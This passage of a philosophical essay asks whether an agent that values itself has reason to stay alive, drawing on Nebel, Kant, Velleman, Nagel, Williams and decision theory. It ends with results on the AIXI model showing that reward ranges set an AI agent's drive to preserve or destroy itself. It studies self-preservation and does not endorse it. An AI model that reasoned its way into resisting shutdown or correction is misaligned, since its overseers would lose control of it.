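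Quigley answers that we have reason to protect opera because its lovers would suffer from losing it. Nebel had already considered this reply. He imagines that the opera lovers would get something new that left them very slightly better off overall, and thinks he should still prevent the loss. Quigley also doubts that the planets deserve concern for their own sake, and says they have little to do with the everyday habit of holding on to things. He may be right about planets, but the unappreciated work of art is more important here, because an agent that nobody values, including itself, is in the same position.

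Quigley's own theory also starts from attachment, but it doesn't require the object to be valuable. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser that he knew was nothing special. Quigley thinks Cohen still had a reason to keep it, because losing things we are attached to hurts. The theory even covers some things that have never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, Quigley thinks it would be better to build her that house than a different, slightly better one.

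He then asks why we shouldn't train ourselves out of such attachments, and answers that people who are always looking for improvements, in their marriages for example, tend to be less happy than people who are content with what they have. This is a plausible defence of keeping one's house or spouse, but it works less well for keeping oneself, because a man who dies isn't there to miss himself as he would miss a lost home. The pain of the broken attachment falls on his family and friends instead.

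### Status-value and what is good for a thing

Nebel thinks the case for replacement rests on a mistaken picture of value as something like mass. If we replace one three-gram object with another, we lose no mass. On Moore's view, goodness works the same way, so we lose nothing if we replace one person with another whose life contains as much good. Nebel thinks this picture leaves out two kinds of value. One is status-value, the worth for one's own sake that Kantians mean when they say people have dignity rather than a price. The other is how well things go for a particular being. This comes in degrees, but what is good for one person and what is good for another don't add up to a single total.

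He connects the two by saying that if something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it. This leads to his own principle, *object-affecting conservatism*. If a thing with status-value is better off for lasting, that gives us a reason to preserve it, even if something else just as worth caring about could replace it.

The principle explains why a replacement doesn't make up for the loss. Suppose Clara's whole life will have been worth 50 to her if she dies today and 60 if she lives another ten years. We have reason to prefer the second for her sake. Now suppose her death would allow somebody else to exist, with a life worth 70 to him. Nebel appeals to the view, which many philosophers accept, that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if he never existed there would be nobody for whom that was worse. So we have no reason to create the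 new person for his sake, and our reason to preserve Clara remains.

Nebel argues that the same argument doesn't rule out death being bad for Clara, even though she won't exist afterwards. We are comparing two possible lives as wholes, not her condition after death with her condition while alive, and the longer life is better for her. But if her extra years would be so painful that they brought the total down to 40, the principle would give us no reason to prolong her life.

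The principle also deals with the earlier cases. Pleasure is good for people but has no status-value, so we needn't preserve a particular sensation. Rubbing out a pavement drawing before the artist meant it to fade may be bad for the drawing, but it isn't good for the drawing to last for ever. Nebel mentions that, on some views, a life may also have a proper end, and there might be no reason to prolong it past that point. We have no reason to preserve the Nazi Party, even if that would be good for it, because it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

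Many readers will doubt that anything can be good or bad for a drawing. Nebel doesn't insist that it can, and his principle doesn't require it. If nothing is good for the drawing, the principle gives us no reason to preserve it. But hardly anyone doubts that things can go well or badly for an ordinary person.

### Preserving things so that someone can engage with them

Matthes thinks a thing's value alone never gives us a reason to preserve it. In his view, valuable things give us reasons to engage with them in suitable ways, such as looking at a painting or spending time with a friend. He thinks we have reason to preserve a thing only if, and because, someone can engage with it now or later.

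Matthes imagines that someone locks the *Mona Lisa* in a lightless vault three miles underground. Robots control the humidity and restore the colours, but nobody will ever see the painting again. Matthes says that it is still valuable, but he sees no point in preserving it. He also notes that the reason to preserve a work depends on people being able to engage with it, but not the reverse. We would have reason to look at Picasso's *Guernica* today even if we couldn't save it from destruction tonight, but it is hard to see why we should save it if nobody could ever engage with it.

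One might object that preserving a thing is simply a way of showing respect for it and needs no further purpose, just as people jump for joy without hoping to achieve anything. Matthes replies that what counts as respect depends on why the thing is worth valuing. A father who says he respects his daughter's intellect but forbids her to go to college does not respect it. Likewise, the owner who keeps the painting in a vault does not respect the painting.

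This is a good argument against locking the painting away, but it doesn't show that destroying a painting already out of reach would be fine. Someone who agrees with Nebel that we have reason to protect distant planets will probably think we have some reason to spare the painting too. Others take the vault example to show that preservation matters only as a means.

For a person, the disagreement may have fewer practical consequences. Matthes describes engagement as the process by which a valuable thing becomes good for someone. An agent that walks out of a fire and goes on thinking, working and seeing its friends can presumably engage with its own life, and its friends can engage with it, which would meet Matthes's condition. The condition would not be met if the agent could survive only in a permanent coma, in a place nobody could reach.

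### The agent in the fire

Ann and Ben, the two people in the burning building, both know they are valuable, but only Ann gives her own existence any weight. Whether each has a reason to leave depends on which principle is true.

| Principle | Ann | Ben | A patient who faces only agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attitudinal | Yes, if she is attached to herself | No | Yes, if attached to himself |
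| Object-affecting | Yes, if living on is good for her | Yes, if living on is good for him | No |

Existential conservatism gives Ben a reason to leave as long as he is valuable as more than a means, whatever he feels about himself. A firefighter who could easily carry him out would have the same reason, so the principle gives Ben no special responsibility for himself. It also gives a reason to prolong the life of a patient whose remaining weeks hold nothing but pain, simply because he exists and is valuable, though most people would at least want to know how this helps the patient.

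On the attitudinal view, Ann has a reason if she is attached to herself. Ben doesn't have one, and Scheffler thinks we have no general duty to care about every valuable thing. So the view gives a reason only to the agent that already wants to leave. According to Cholbi, Scheffler also thinks that much of our fear of death is a special panic at the thought that the subject of all our thoughts will cease to exist, and that this fear is a rational response to a threat. That may explain why most people are like Ann, but we would need a further argument to show that Ben is irrational if he feels no panic.

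Nebel's principle can give Ben a reason despite his indifference, which makes it the most promising of the three for the argument from valuing oneself. The argument then needs two facts about the agent:

1. I have status-value.
2. Going on existing would be good for me.
3. If a thing has status-value, there is reason to preserve it when and because that is good for it.
4. So there is reason to preserve me.

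Ben's belief that he is valuable supports at most the first line. The second depends on what makes a life go well. If enjoyment is good for people whether or not they want more of it, and Ben would enjoy the years ahead, then living on is good for him. But some philosophers think a person's life goes well only to the extent that he gets what he wants. Everything Ben cares about is worth 50 to him whether he lives or dies, so on their view survival does him no good, and Nebel's principle gives him no reason to leave. Anyone who uses the principle against Ben therefore has to defend a theory of well-being first.

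### How much the reason weighs

Even if Ben has a reason to leave, it doesn't follow that he ought to. In all three of his principles, Nebel claims only that there is some reason to preserve a thing. Cohen likewise declines to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths, in a draft quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber.

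Quigley suggests that the bias could be pictured as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as, for illustration, 1.2 times as valuable as it is. Suppose again that the agent's existence adds 10 units of good, and that its death would allow something new to come into existence. With the bias, the agent's existence counts as 12 units. So it should not give up its life for a replacement worth 11, but it should for one worth 13, unless there is some other reason not to.

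Suppose the agent could save an existing thing worth 12 by staying to hold a door open. If the bias covers everything that already exists, as Cohen's view suggests, the other thing counts for 14.4 and the agent should stay. If the bias covers only what is familiar, as on Quigley's view, and the other thing is unfamiliar, the agent and the other thing both count for 12. A bias towards existing things favours an agent over possible replacements, but not over other existing things.

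In the fire as first described, nothing tells against leaving, so any reason to leave is enough, whatever the size of the multiplier.

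## Respecting oneself and staying alive

Quigley's multiplier treats the agent's worth as a quantity, so something bigger can always outweigh it. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, denied that a person's worth is like this. He distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by something else as one loaf of bread can replace another, from things with dignity, which have no equivalent. He thought that rational beings have dignity because they can give themselves moral laws, and that the right response to dignity is respect.

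An agent that values itself in this way won't give up its life for a replacement, whether the replacement is worth 11 or 13. But respecting something can be different from keeping it going. A newspaper can respect a widow's privacy without trying to give her more of it. Kant thought that respect for oneself does rule out suicide, at least as an escape from a life that has become a burden, and gave two arguments for this.

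### Self-love and the life it exists to further

Kant imagines a man whose misfortunes have brought him to despair, but who can still ask himself whether ending his life would violate a duty. To answer, he examines the man's *maxim*, which is the principle he would be acting on:

1. The man's maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more trouble than pleasure.
2. An action is contrary to duty if its maxim could not be a universal law of nature.
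3. The function of self-love is to make people further their lives.
4. A nature in which the same feeling destroyed life by law would contradict itself, so it could not exist.
5. So ending his life would be contrary to duty.

This argument has few supporters. Uleman (2016), in *No King and No Torture*, quotes several Kant scholars who reject it, although she tries to defend it herself. The argument looks weak next to Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did that, nobody would believe such promises, and he wouldn't get his loan. The man in despair's plan would work just as well if everyone in his position did the same, because it doesn't depend on other people believing him.

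So the argument has to depend on what "nature" means, and Uleman shows that the word's usual senses don't help. The laws of physics would not break down if people ended their lives. Kant can't be telling us never to act against our animal instinct to live, because he thinks we should accept execution rather than give false testimony. He can't appeal to nature's purposes either, because he holds that any account of those purposes has to fit what we observe. If self-love leads people to preserve themselves in some conditions and not in others, we were wrong about its purpose.

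The third line is doubtful anyway. *About the Groundwork*, an online commentary, cites Bruce Aune's suggestion that self-love might aim at the most satisfying span of life instead of the longest. Similarly, the same wish for comfort leads people to put on a coat in January and take it off in June, without contradiction. The commentary also cites Korsgaard and Paul Guyer's objection that if self-love exists only to further life, the man goes against that purpose whatever anyone else does, so there is no point in imagining his maxim as a universal law.

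Uleman proposes that "nature" here means a community of people who live under moral laws. They keep the laws either out of respect for them or because of ordinary wants and fears, including the wish to stay alive. She thinks someone set on suicide has given up both motives, so if everyone did the same, nobody would have any reason to keep the laws. This explains why Kant wrote about suicide with such alarm. But the man's maxim applies only when the future looks worse than not existing, and a community that accepted it could still be full of people with ordinary wants and fears.

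Even a sound version of the argument would show little about an agent that reasons from its own worth, because that worth plays no part in it. The argument also doesn't apply to Ben, the man in the burning building who gives his existence no weight, because he isn't trying to escape a miserable future.

### Using oneself merely as a means

Kant's second argument does start from the worth of persons:

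1. Rational nature exists as an end in itself.
2. So one must never treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means.
3. Someone who ends his life to escape a burdensome condition uses a person merely as a means to keeping his condition bearable until the end.
4. So he acts contrary to duty.

"Humanity" means the capacity to set ends and reason about them, which beings of other species could also have. Kant assumes the first line and promises to justify it later. Korsgaard has her own argument that every agent must value its humanity.

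The third line is hard to accept. Kant says that a borrower who lies uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not possibly share the end of the action. The lender would refuse the loan if he knew the truth. But a man who decides about his own life does share the end, since it is his own. It is also odd to call him a means to a bearable condition that he won't be there to enjoy. Perhaps Kant pictures him as shortening his life to keep up its quality. That would treat the life as a means to a better life, but it isn't clear that it treats the man as a means to anything.

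Kant's argument applies only to dying to escape a burden. Someone who dies because he refuses to give false testimony isn't escaping anything, and Kant postpones the question of whether one may risk one's life to save it. So even if everything in the argument is true, it doesn't follow that an agent must preserve itself whatever its reason for dying.

### An end that already exists

Most ends are things we try to bring about, as a builder does with a house. Kant says a rational being is a different sort of end, one that already exists and that we should think of as something "never to be acted against". Does this require an agent to keep itself in existence, or only to avoid treating itself in certain ways?

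On a cautious reading, Kant forbids only conduct that fails to respect a person. Whether ending a life is disrespectful then depends on why someone does it, even though destroying a thing might seem the most obvious way to act against it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which Uleman quotes, Kant writes that to commit suicide is "to root out the existence of morality itself from the world", which sounds like an objection to a loss. But if the loss were the whole objection, we could make up for it by bringing more rational beings into the world, and an end that is not to be brought about gives us no reason to do that.

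Both readings give a prohibition rather than a goal. Suppose a guard can stop a murderer from killing two prisoners only by killing a third himself. He should kill the third if his goal is to keep as many persons as possible alive, but not if persons are ends that he must never act against. Similarly, an agent can obey a rule against destroying itself without trying to live as long as possible. For example, a patient who turns down a gruelling treatment that would give him three more months has not necessarily acted against himself.

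The agent in the fire isn't destroying itself either, since the fire will do that. To give it a reason to leave, we need a duty to promote humanity in oneself, and not just to refrain from harming it. Kant recognises such a duty when he says that we should develop our talents as well as avoid acting against humanity in ourselves, and a dead agent can't develop its talents. But he classes this as a wide duty, which most readers take to leave some freedom about when and how much to do. This reason for staying alive also treats survival as a means to developing one's talents.

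### Value in a person and value for a person

In a brief to the US Supreme Court supporting assisted suicide, published in *The New York Review of Books* in 1997, Ronald Dworkin and several other philosophers argued that people have a right to live and die by their own convictions about the value of their lives. Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, objects that this ignores the difference between how good a life is for the person living it and the value of the person himself. He agrees that the person is usually the best judge of how good his life is for him. But he thinks the person has no special authority over his own value as a person, because it isn't a benefit that he receives. Velleman identifies this second kind of value with Kant's dignity, and it resembles Nebel's status-value.

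Velleman had just begun a year of chemotherapy when he heard a fellow philosopher defend his own right to keep smoking and die early. The smoker thought the pleasure was worth the years he might lose. Velleman felt insulted, as if the remark were against a group he belonged to, and he later decided that the group was persons. The smoker had talked as if he could lose only benefits by dying early, and other benefits could replace them.

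The argument behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person is what it makes sense to want for his sake, out of concern for him.
2. So what is good for him matters only if he matters.
3. He does matter, and this value does not consist in being good for anyone.
4. A value that depends on another value cannot outweigh it.
5. So no benefit to a person can outweigh the value of the person.
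6. So someone who ends his life because he isn't getting enough out of it wrongly treats himself as a thing with a price.

The first line comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Velleman supports the second by noting that people who hate themselves after doing something shameful may stop caring how life treats them. The third is meant to avoid a regress. If Clara mattered only because she was good for David, David would have to matter too, and if he mattered only because he was good for someone else, we still wouldn't have found anyone whose good was worth caring about. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* quotes Velleman's slogan for the idea, "Your interests matter because you matter", and finds similar arguments in theology. The fourth line rests on a comparison with means and ends. If a man carries his keys only to fetch chocolate, the keys can't be worth more to him than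 the chocolate.

Velleman thinks dignity requires us to respect the people who exist, which need not involve keeping them in existence, so he does not conclude that everyone must live as long as possible. He objects to giving up one's life because one gets too little out of it. If Ben stays in the burning building because his chair is comfortable, he makes the same mistake as the smoker. If the agent stays to hold a door open for someone else, it isn't giving up its life for that kind of reason, so the objection doesn't obviously apply.

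#### When dignity is failing

Velleman also thinks that respect can permit, and sometimes require, a person's death when the person can no longer live with dignity. He compares this to librarians destroying tattered books and honour guards destroying tattered flags. Frances Kamm, a philosopher who defends the right to choose death, had described a life entirely focused on unbearable pain. Velleman agrees that death may be justified in such a case, because he thinks the pain has already undermined the person's rational agency by leaving him unable to choose any end except relief. He does not base the justification on relief being worth more than the person.

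Hershenov (2016) finds a problem with this exception. If a person's value comes from his rationality, and an illness has destroyed most of it, he may have too little value left to warrant a respectful death. Velleman could answer that we bury a corpse out of respect for what it once was. But this answer is uncomfortable when applied to the living. Many people have severe cognitive disabilities from birth, and few would say that their lives are an affront to dignity. It would be strange if the same condition were an affront just because someone had not always had it.

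#### Choosing death for one's own sake

Velleman quotes Kamm's view that we can recognise the great value of being a person and still think some conditions are bad enough to overshadow it. In such conditions, she says, one could "decline the honor of being a person". He replies that an honour is a benefit to whoever receives it, and that dignity isn't a benefit. He is right about honours, but Kamm could make the same claim without calling personhood an honour.

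She could also attack his fourth line. A man's good may matter only because he matters, but that doesn't mean the two conflict. A mother at the bedside of her dying son cares about his pain because she cares about him, and for the same reason she may come to hope that he won't have to live through another week of it. She isn't treating him as replaceable. If her son can care about himself in the same way, then he can want to die for his own sake without treating himself as replaceable either. Defenders of this view usually have in mind a settled judgement by someone whose suffering has no other remedy, not a decision made in a crisis that may pass.

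Velleman's account of respect strengthens this reply. If respecting a person does not always mean keeping him in existence, then weighing the benefits and burdens of his further existence doesn't obviously weigh *him* against anything. Velleman compares the case with slavery. People have no right to sell themselves into slavery, even for an excellent price, and he thinks this is because it would violate their personhood, not because it would harm them. But a slave goes on living in a degraded condition, under somebody else's will, and death leaves nobody in such a condition.

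The earlier steps are also open to question. *Senior Literature Review Fall 2018* (2018), a set of course notes from Pomona College, observes that someone who wants a green thing thereby wants a coloured thing, without having a separate desire for colour. Similarly, caring about a person might just be wanting things to go well for him, with no separate concern for him that has to come first.

Velleman later had doubts too. In *Beyond Price* (republished on the website Brewminate), he asks how suicide can violate a person's autonomy when it may also be an exercise of it. He also decides that respect is the wrong attitude to explain why we care about a person's good. He came to think that love rather than self-interest should guide a choice about death, which brings him closer to the mother at the bedside.

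Respect may not give an agent a reason to go on living. Raz (2001), in *Respecting people*, points out that we owe any duties of respect to people, not to their lives. The strength of our duty to respect someone's life does not depend on whether he has a good or bad year. So an agent could respect itself completely and still not know whether another ten years would be good for it. It would have to answer that question under Nebel's principle, which gives a reason to preserve a thing only when preservation is good for that thing.

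### What death takes away

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argues that death is nothing to us because good and evil require awareness, and death ends awareness. He adds that death is absent as long as we exist, and that we no longer exist once it comes, so it concerns neither the living nor the dead. Epicurus wanted to free people from fear, not to recommend dying, and he says that the wise man neither tries to escape life nor fears its end. But if he is right, Ben loses nothing by staying in his chair.

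Nagel (1970), in *Death*, agrees that there is nothing bad about the condition of being dead. Nobody thinks that Shakespeare has suffered more of it than Proust because he died earlier. Death is bad, in Nagel's view, because it takes away the good things that life would have contained. We can measure the loss by comparing whole lives, as Nebel does:

Harm of death = value of the life one would have had − value of the life one has

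Clara's life would be worth 60 to her if she lives on and 50 if she dies today, so dying today would be worse for her by 10. If painful years would reduce the value of the longer life to 40, dying today would be better for her by 10.

Epicurus would object that Clara will never feel the loss. Nagel replies that people can suffer misfortunes without feeling them, as a man does when his friends betray him behind his back. He also describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would pity him because of what he was and could have been. Nagel thinks we should pity the dead for the same reason.

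We can still ask when Clara suffers the harm, since it can't be while she is alive and she doesn't exist afterwards. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, agrees with Epicurus that there is no time when death harms us, but denies that it therefore does us no harm. The 10 units are a difference between two whole lives, and such a difference doesn't have to occur at a particular time, just as the difference in height between two brothers doesn't have to be in a particular place.

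Another objection comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, who argued that nobody is troubled by the endless time before he was born, so the time after his death should be no worse. Nagel answers that Clara's death deprives her of the time she would otherwise have lived. Her birth did not deprive her of any earlier life, because she could not have been born much earlier. A child born fifty years before her would have been somebody else.

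The comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Clara is thirty and has an undetected illness that would have killed her a week after the fire. According to the formula, the fire deprives her of only one week, although her friends will think she has lost half a century. Nagel raises the related question of how possible a longer life has to be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and death at 82 may not be one for a human being either. He doesn't settle the question, but notes that a person's future seems open-ended to that person, with no natural limit to the good things it might hold.

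Some philosophers still side with Epicurus. He thought that pleasure is good, which makes it puzzling how losing years of pleasure could be nothing to us. Voorhoeve defends him by developing an Epicurean idea of a complete life, which places a high value on pleasures we produce by exercising reason and taking control of our lives. If a life can be complete in this sense, a person who has had one doesn't need more time. That may console someone at the end of a long and satisfying life. Ben would have to show that his life was complete before he could use this argument to justify staying in his chair.

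### Whether being alive is itself a good

Nagel thinks most people would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. So he doesn't think bodily survival alone has value for a person. But he says perception, desire, activity and thought are widely regarded as great benefits in themselves, even though both misery and happiness require them.

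Raz (2001) goes further in *The value of staying alive*, arguing that life is a precondition of good things and is normally good if it contains them, but is not good in itself. On his view, living longer is worth as much as the activities, relationships and experiences that would fill the extra time.

Nagel and Raz differ over a year whose pleasures and pains exactly balance. Suppose that nothing else in the year adds or subtracts value, except perhaps being conscious and active. Nagel's remarks suggest that being conscious and active is good in itself, so the year is still worth having. If it has no value in itself, the year makes no difference to the person. Raz could come closer to Nagel's view by counting perceiving and thinking among the contents of a life, but he would want to know what the person was perceiving and thinking about.

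Raz takes his view to support a version of Epicurus's claim that death is nothing to us, although for different reasons. On Raz's view, a person who dies can miss out on very good years, but loses nothing of value beyond what those years would have contained. So an agent deciding whether to preserve itself can't rely only on the thought that it could have no good things without life, because it could have no bad things without life either.

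### Desires that give a reason to go on

Bernard Williams observed in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that many of our desires are conditional on being alive. A man who expects to live through the winter wants a warm coat, but he doesn't want to live through the winter so that he can wear it. If he began to wonder whether to go on living, his desire for the coat would not help him decide.

Williams then considers someone who thinks seriously about suicide and decides against it. Something makes him want to go on, and it can't be a desire he has only on the assumption that he will be alive, since that is what he is deciding. Williams calls desires that don't depend on this assumption *categorical desires*. A woman who wants to finish her novel, or to see her daughter grow up, may have one. If she can get what she wants only by staying alive, she has a reason to avoid death.

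This doesn't require the future to be pleasant. The novelist may expect ten miserable years and still want to finish the book. Nagel's account depends on whether those years would be good for her overall, while Williams's depends only on what she wants and whether death would prevent it. But she could lose her reason to go on living. Williams's essay takes its title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir and lived for 342 years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses to take it again. Williams thought that any human life would eventually become like hers if it went on long enough, because a person's character can support only so many desires. Critics have found this too pessimistic, since people often pick up new interests and many pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated.

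A categorical desire gives its owner a reason to survive only if death would frustrate it. If the woman wants her daughter to be happy, and the daughter will be just as happy without her, that desire gives her no reason to live. A desire to look after her daughter herself would give her one. Ann has a categorical desire to exist, but Ben has no desire that his death would frustrate, so Williams's argument gives him no reason to leave the building, however valuable he is.

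But leaving might still be good for Ben. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) describes a theory on which it is good for people to realize their values knowingly and through their own activity. Suppose Ben cares about his garden, knows his neighbour would look after it equally well if Ben died, and has no preference about which of them does it. On this theory, the years he would spend tending the garden would still be good for him, and nobody else could have that good in his place. Nebel's principle would then give him a reason to get out of his chair.

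## What a utility function says about the agent's own death

Whether leaving the building would be good for Ben depends on a theory of well-being. Decision theorists can set that question aside, because they ask only whether an agent's preferences are consistent. If consistent preferences always ranked survival above death, Ben would be irrational to stay in his chair, and nobody would need a bridge premise to show it.

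### Four conditions on preferences

The standard account of how preferences should fit together comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They considered preferences among *lotteries*, each of which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. They proposed four conditions, or axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
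2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
3. **Continuity.** If B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
4. **Independence.** Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two lotteries does not change which one the agent prefers.

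*Decision Theory FAQ*, by the forum writer crazy88, illustrates the independence axiom with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer a 55 per cent chance of an apple to a 55 per cent chance of an orange, if the remaining 45 per cent is a chance of cholera in both cases.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. None of the conditions refers to the agent's existence. Ann, who gives 60 to leaving the building and 50 to staying, meets them, and so does Ben, who gives 50 to both. A third person who gave 50 to leaving and 60 to dying would meet them too.

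Completeness requires an agent to have some attitude to its own death, if death is one of the outcomes. But many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other conditions. An agent that has never thought about dying meets this requirement, since it could fill the gap as Ann does or as Ben does.

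The continuity axiom limits how strongly an agent can prefer survival. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, though a car might kill them on the way, even if they say they would accept no risk of death for $10. If a woman gives death a utility of 0, an ordinary day 0.999999 and the same day with an extra $10 a utility of 1, she will accept a risk of death of up to one in a million for the money. An agent that refused every risk of death, however small, for every possible gain would violate the axiom, which rules out giving absolute priority to either survival or dying.

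According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances. But the agent in the fire has to rely on its own guess about whether the stairs will hold. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like this in 1954, but one of his axioms is hard to satisfy when the agent might die. It requires an agent to rank outcomes in the same order whichever state the world is in, yet a man who prefers owning a warm coat to owning none won't care either way in a state where he is dead by winter.

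We can repair this by including the man's survival in the outcome, so that owning a coat while alive differs from owning one while dead. But Savage also assumed that agents have preferences about every combination of states and outcomes. The man would then have to rank an act that leaves him alive in his coat in a state where the cold has killed him. This is a difficulty for Savage's theory, but solving it wouldn't require the man to prefer being alive. Savage does require agents to prefer some options to others, and Ben meets that condition by liking his chair.

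### What the zero means

The theorem leaves us free to choose the unit and the zero point of the utility scale. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does

u′ = a × u + b

for any positive number a and any number b. We can subtract 55 from both of Ann's numbers, which gives her 5 for leaving and −5 for staying. She hasn't started to dread death, and we would describe the same preferences if we added 1,000 to both.

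So there is no fact about how much utility death, taken by itself, has for Ann. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explains that zero has a special meaning only if we assume that some particular option deserves it. Some economists and computer scientists give death a utility of zero, which may seem natural, but that choice doesn't settle whether life should get a positive or negative number.

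### Preferences and oughts

The philosopher Michael Resnik wrote in a textbook that individual decision theory draws no distinction, "either moral or rational", between the goals of making a million dollars, being a missionary, being a sadist and killing oneself (quoted in Schmidtz 2008, *Choosing Ends*).

Schmidtz thinks that reason can do more than this. He describes Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career and decides to become a surgeon. She later pursues surgery for its own sake, but she had a reason to adopt it as an end. Survival is different, he says, because most of us never chose it as a goal but find that we already have it. We would need a reason to reject it. This would count against a person who, on a whim, gave up wanting to live, but not against Ben, who has no such goal to reject.

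Schmidtz also distinguishes valuing a thing from having it as a goal. He values his car while it is parked on a hill, but he has to act only when the brake fails. Similarly, Ann can value her existence for years without that affecting any of her decisions. Her extra 10 units change what she does only when some of her options are more likely to kill her than others.

Even if the theory doesn't determine what Ben should want, it might still imply something about what he ought to do. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) distinguish two interpretations. On the descriptive interpretation, people do maximize expected utility, and Ann's numbers help explain why she walks out, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. On the normative interpretation, people ought to maximize expected utility, which is a requirement that their attitudes and choices fit together. If Ann prefers leaving but stays, she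 can restore the fit by leaving or by ceasing to prefer it, as under Broome's wide-scope principle.

Ben can't get advice about living or dying from his utility function either. To construct it, we would have to ask him which lotteries he prefers, including some in which he dies. crazy88 reports the objection that an agent who can answer such questions already knows what to choose. This goes too far, because the answers to a few simple questions could help Ben with a complicated gamble. But they couldn't help him decide whether to prefer life to death, since we would have to ask him for that preference to construct the function.

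### Two ways to want a good life

An agent that wants its life to go well may still have to choose between a long life and a better one. Here are two lives, with the quality of each year on a scale where zero is a year no better or worse than not living it:

| | Years | Quality of each year | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A | 50 | 8 | 400 | 8 |
| Life B | 80 | 7 | 560 | 7 |

An agent whose utility is the total prefers life B, while one whose utility is the average prefers life A. Both can rank every life and every gamble between lives, so both satisfy the four axioms. Both also care about how their lives go.

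An agent that maximizes the total quality of its life over time and one that maximizes the average could disagree about whether to leave a burning building. If each has lived for 50 years at quality 8 and can expect another 30 years at quality 6, leaving would raise the total from 400 to 580 but lower the average from 8 to 7.25. The agent that maximizes the total would leave, while the other would stay even though it expects the years ahead to be good.

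Many people will think that the second agent has misunderstood what makes a life go well. Maximizing the average can also, strangely, favor prolonging a bad life. Someone who has had ten years at −5 and faces ten more at −4 would raise her average from −5 to −4.5 by living through them, even though her total would fall from −50 to −90. These are good objections to the average as a theory of well-being, but they don't show that an agent guided by it has inconsistent preferences.

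The ranking by total depends on where we put the zero of quality. If we subtract 6 from the quality of every year, life A has a total of 50 × 2 = 100 and life B has a total of 80 × 1 = 80, so the first agent now prefers life A. The ranking by average stays the same. An agent that adds up the years therefore needs to know how good a year has to be before it is worth having.

### Death as missing probability

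A theoretical agent called AIXI depends on its zero point in the same way. Marcus Hutter devised it as a model of ideal machine intelligence, though no real computer could run it. At every step AIXI takes an action and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a number called a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards for less.

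Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. So the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, it may expect one percept with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, which leaves 0.1 unassigned. In general:

Missing probability = 1 − Σ P(percept | history, action)

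In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at that step. AIXI chooses each action after receiving the latest percept. If no percept arrives, it can't act again, and they think it natural to call this death.

Death could also be modeled as a state that the agent never leaves, in which it receives the same percept and the same reward forever. Martin and colleagues proved that this model is equivalent to one in which percepts stop at death, provided the reward for being dead is zero. Death then adds nothing to the expected sum of rewards in either model, since the agent receives either no percepts or percepts with zero reward. An agent whose percepts stop at death therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though nobody assigned it that value.

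They then proved two theorems about a version of the agent that knows how its environment works:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some action has a value other than zero.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

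An agent might have a choice between living for ten more steps, with a reward of 0.5 at each, and dying at once. If it doesn't discount later rewards, living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from the reward for each step that it is alive, living is worth 10 × (−0.5) = −5 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die.

### Why subtracting one makes a difference

This may seem to contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that we can add or subtract a constant without changing the preferences that a utility function represents. But they were talking about a constant that applies to every outcome, including death:

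| | Live for ten steps | Die at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from each step alive | −5 | 0 |
| Subtract 10 from every outcome | −5 | −10 |

In the last row, living is still better than dying by 5, and the agent's preferences are unchanged. In the middle row, we subtracted 10 from a life of ten steps and nothing from immediate death, and we would subtract 5 from a life of five steps. Because the amount depends on how long the agent lives, we are not subtracting the same constant from every outcome, and the new numbers represent different preferences.

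We could avoid the reversal by assigning a reward to the death state and lowering it too. If the agent received −1 for each of the ten steps it was dead, dying at once would be worth −10. Multiplying every reward by 2 wouldn't cause a reversal either, since twice zero is zero.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly such an agent tends to preserve itself, and they tentatively suggest using negative rewards to make a dangerous AI destroy itself. They also warn that real agents may behave differently from ideal ones that no computer can run.

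Even with positive rewards, the agent isn't committed to survival at any price. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions. One pays 1 and is safe. The other pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth

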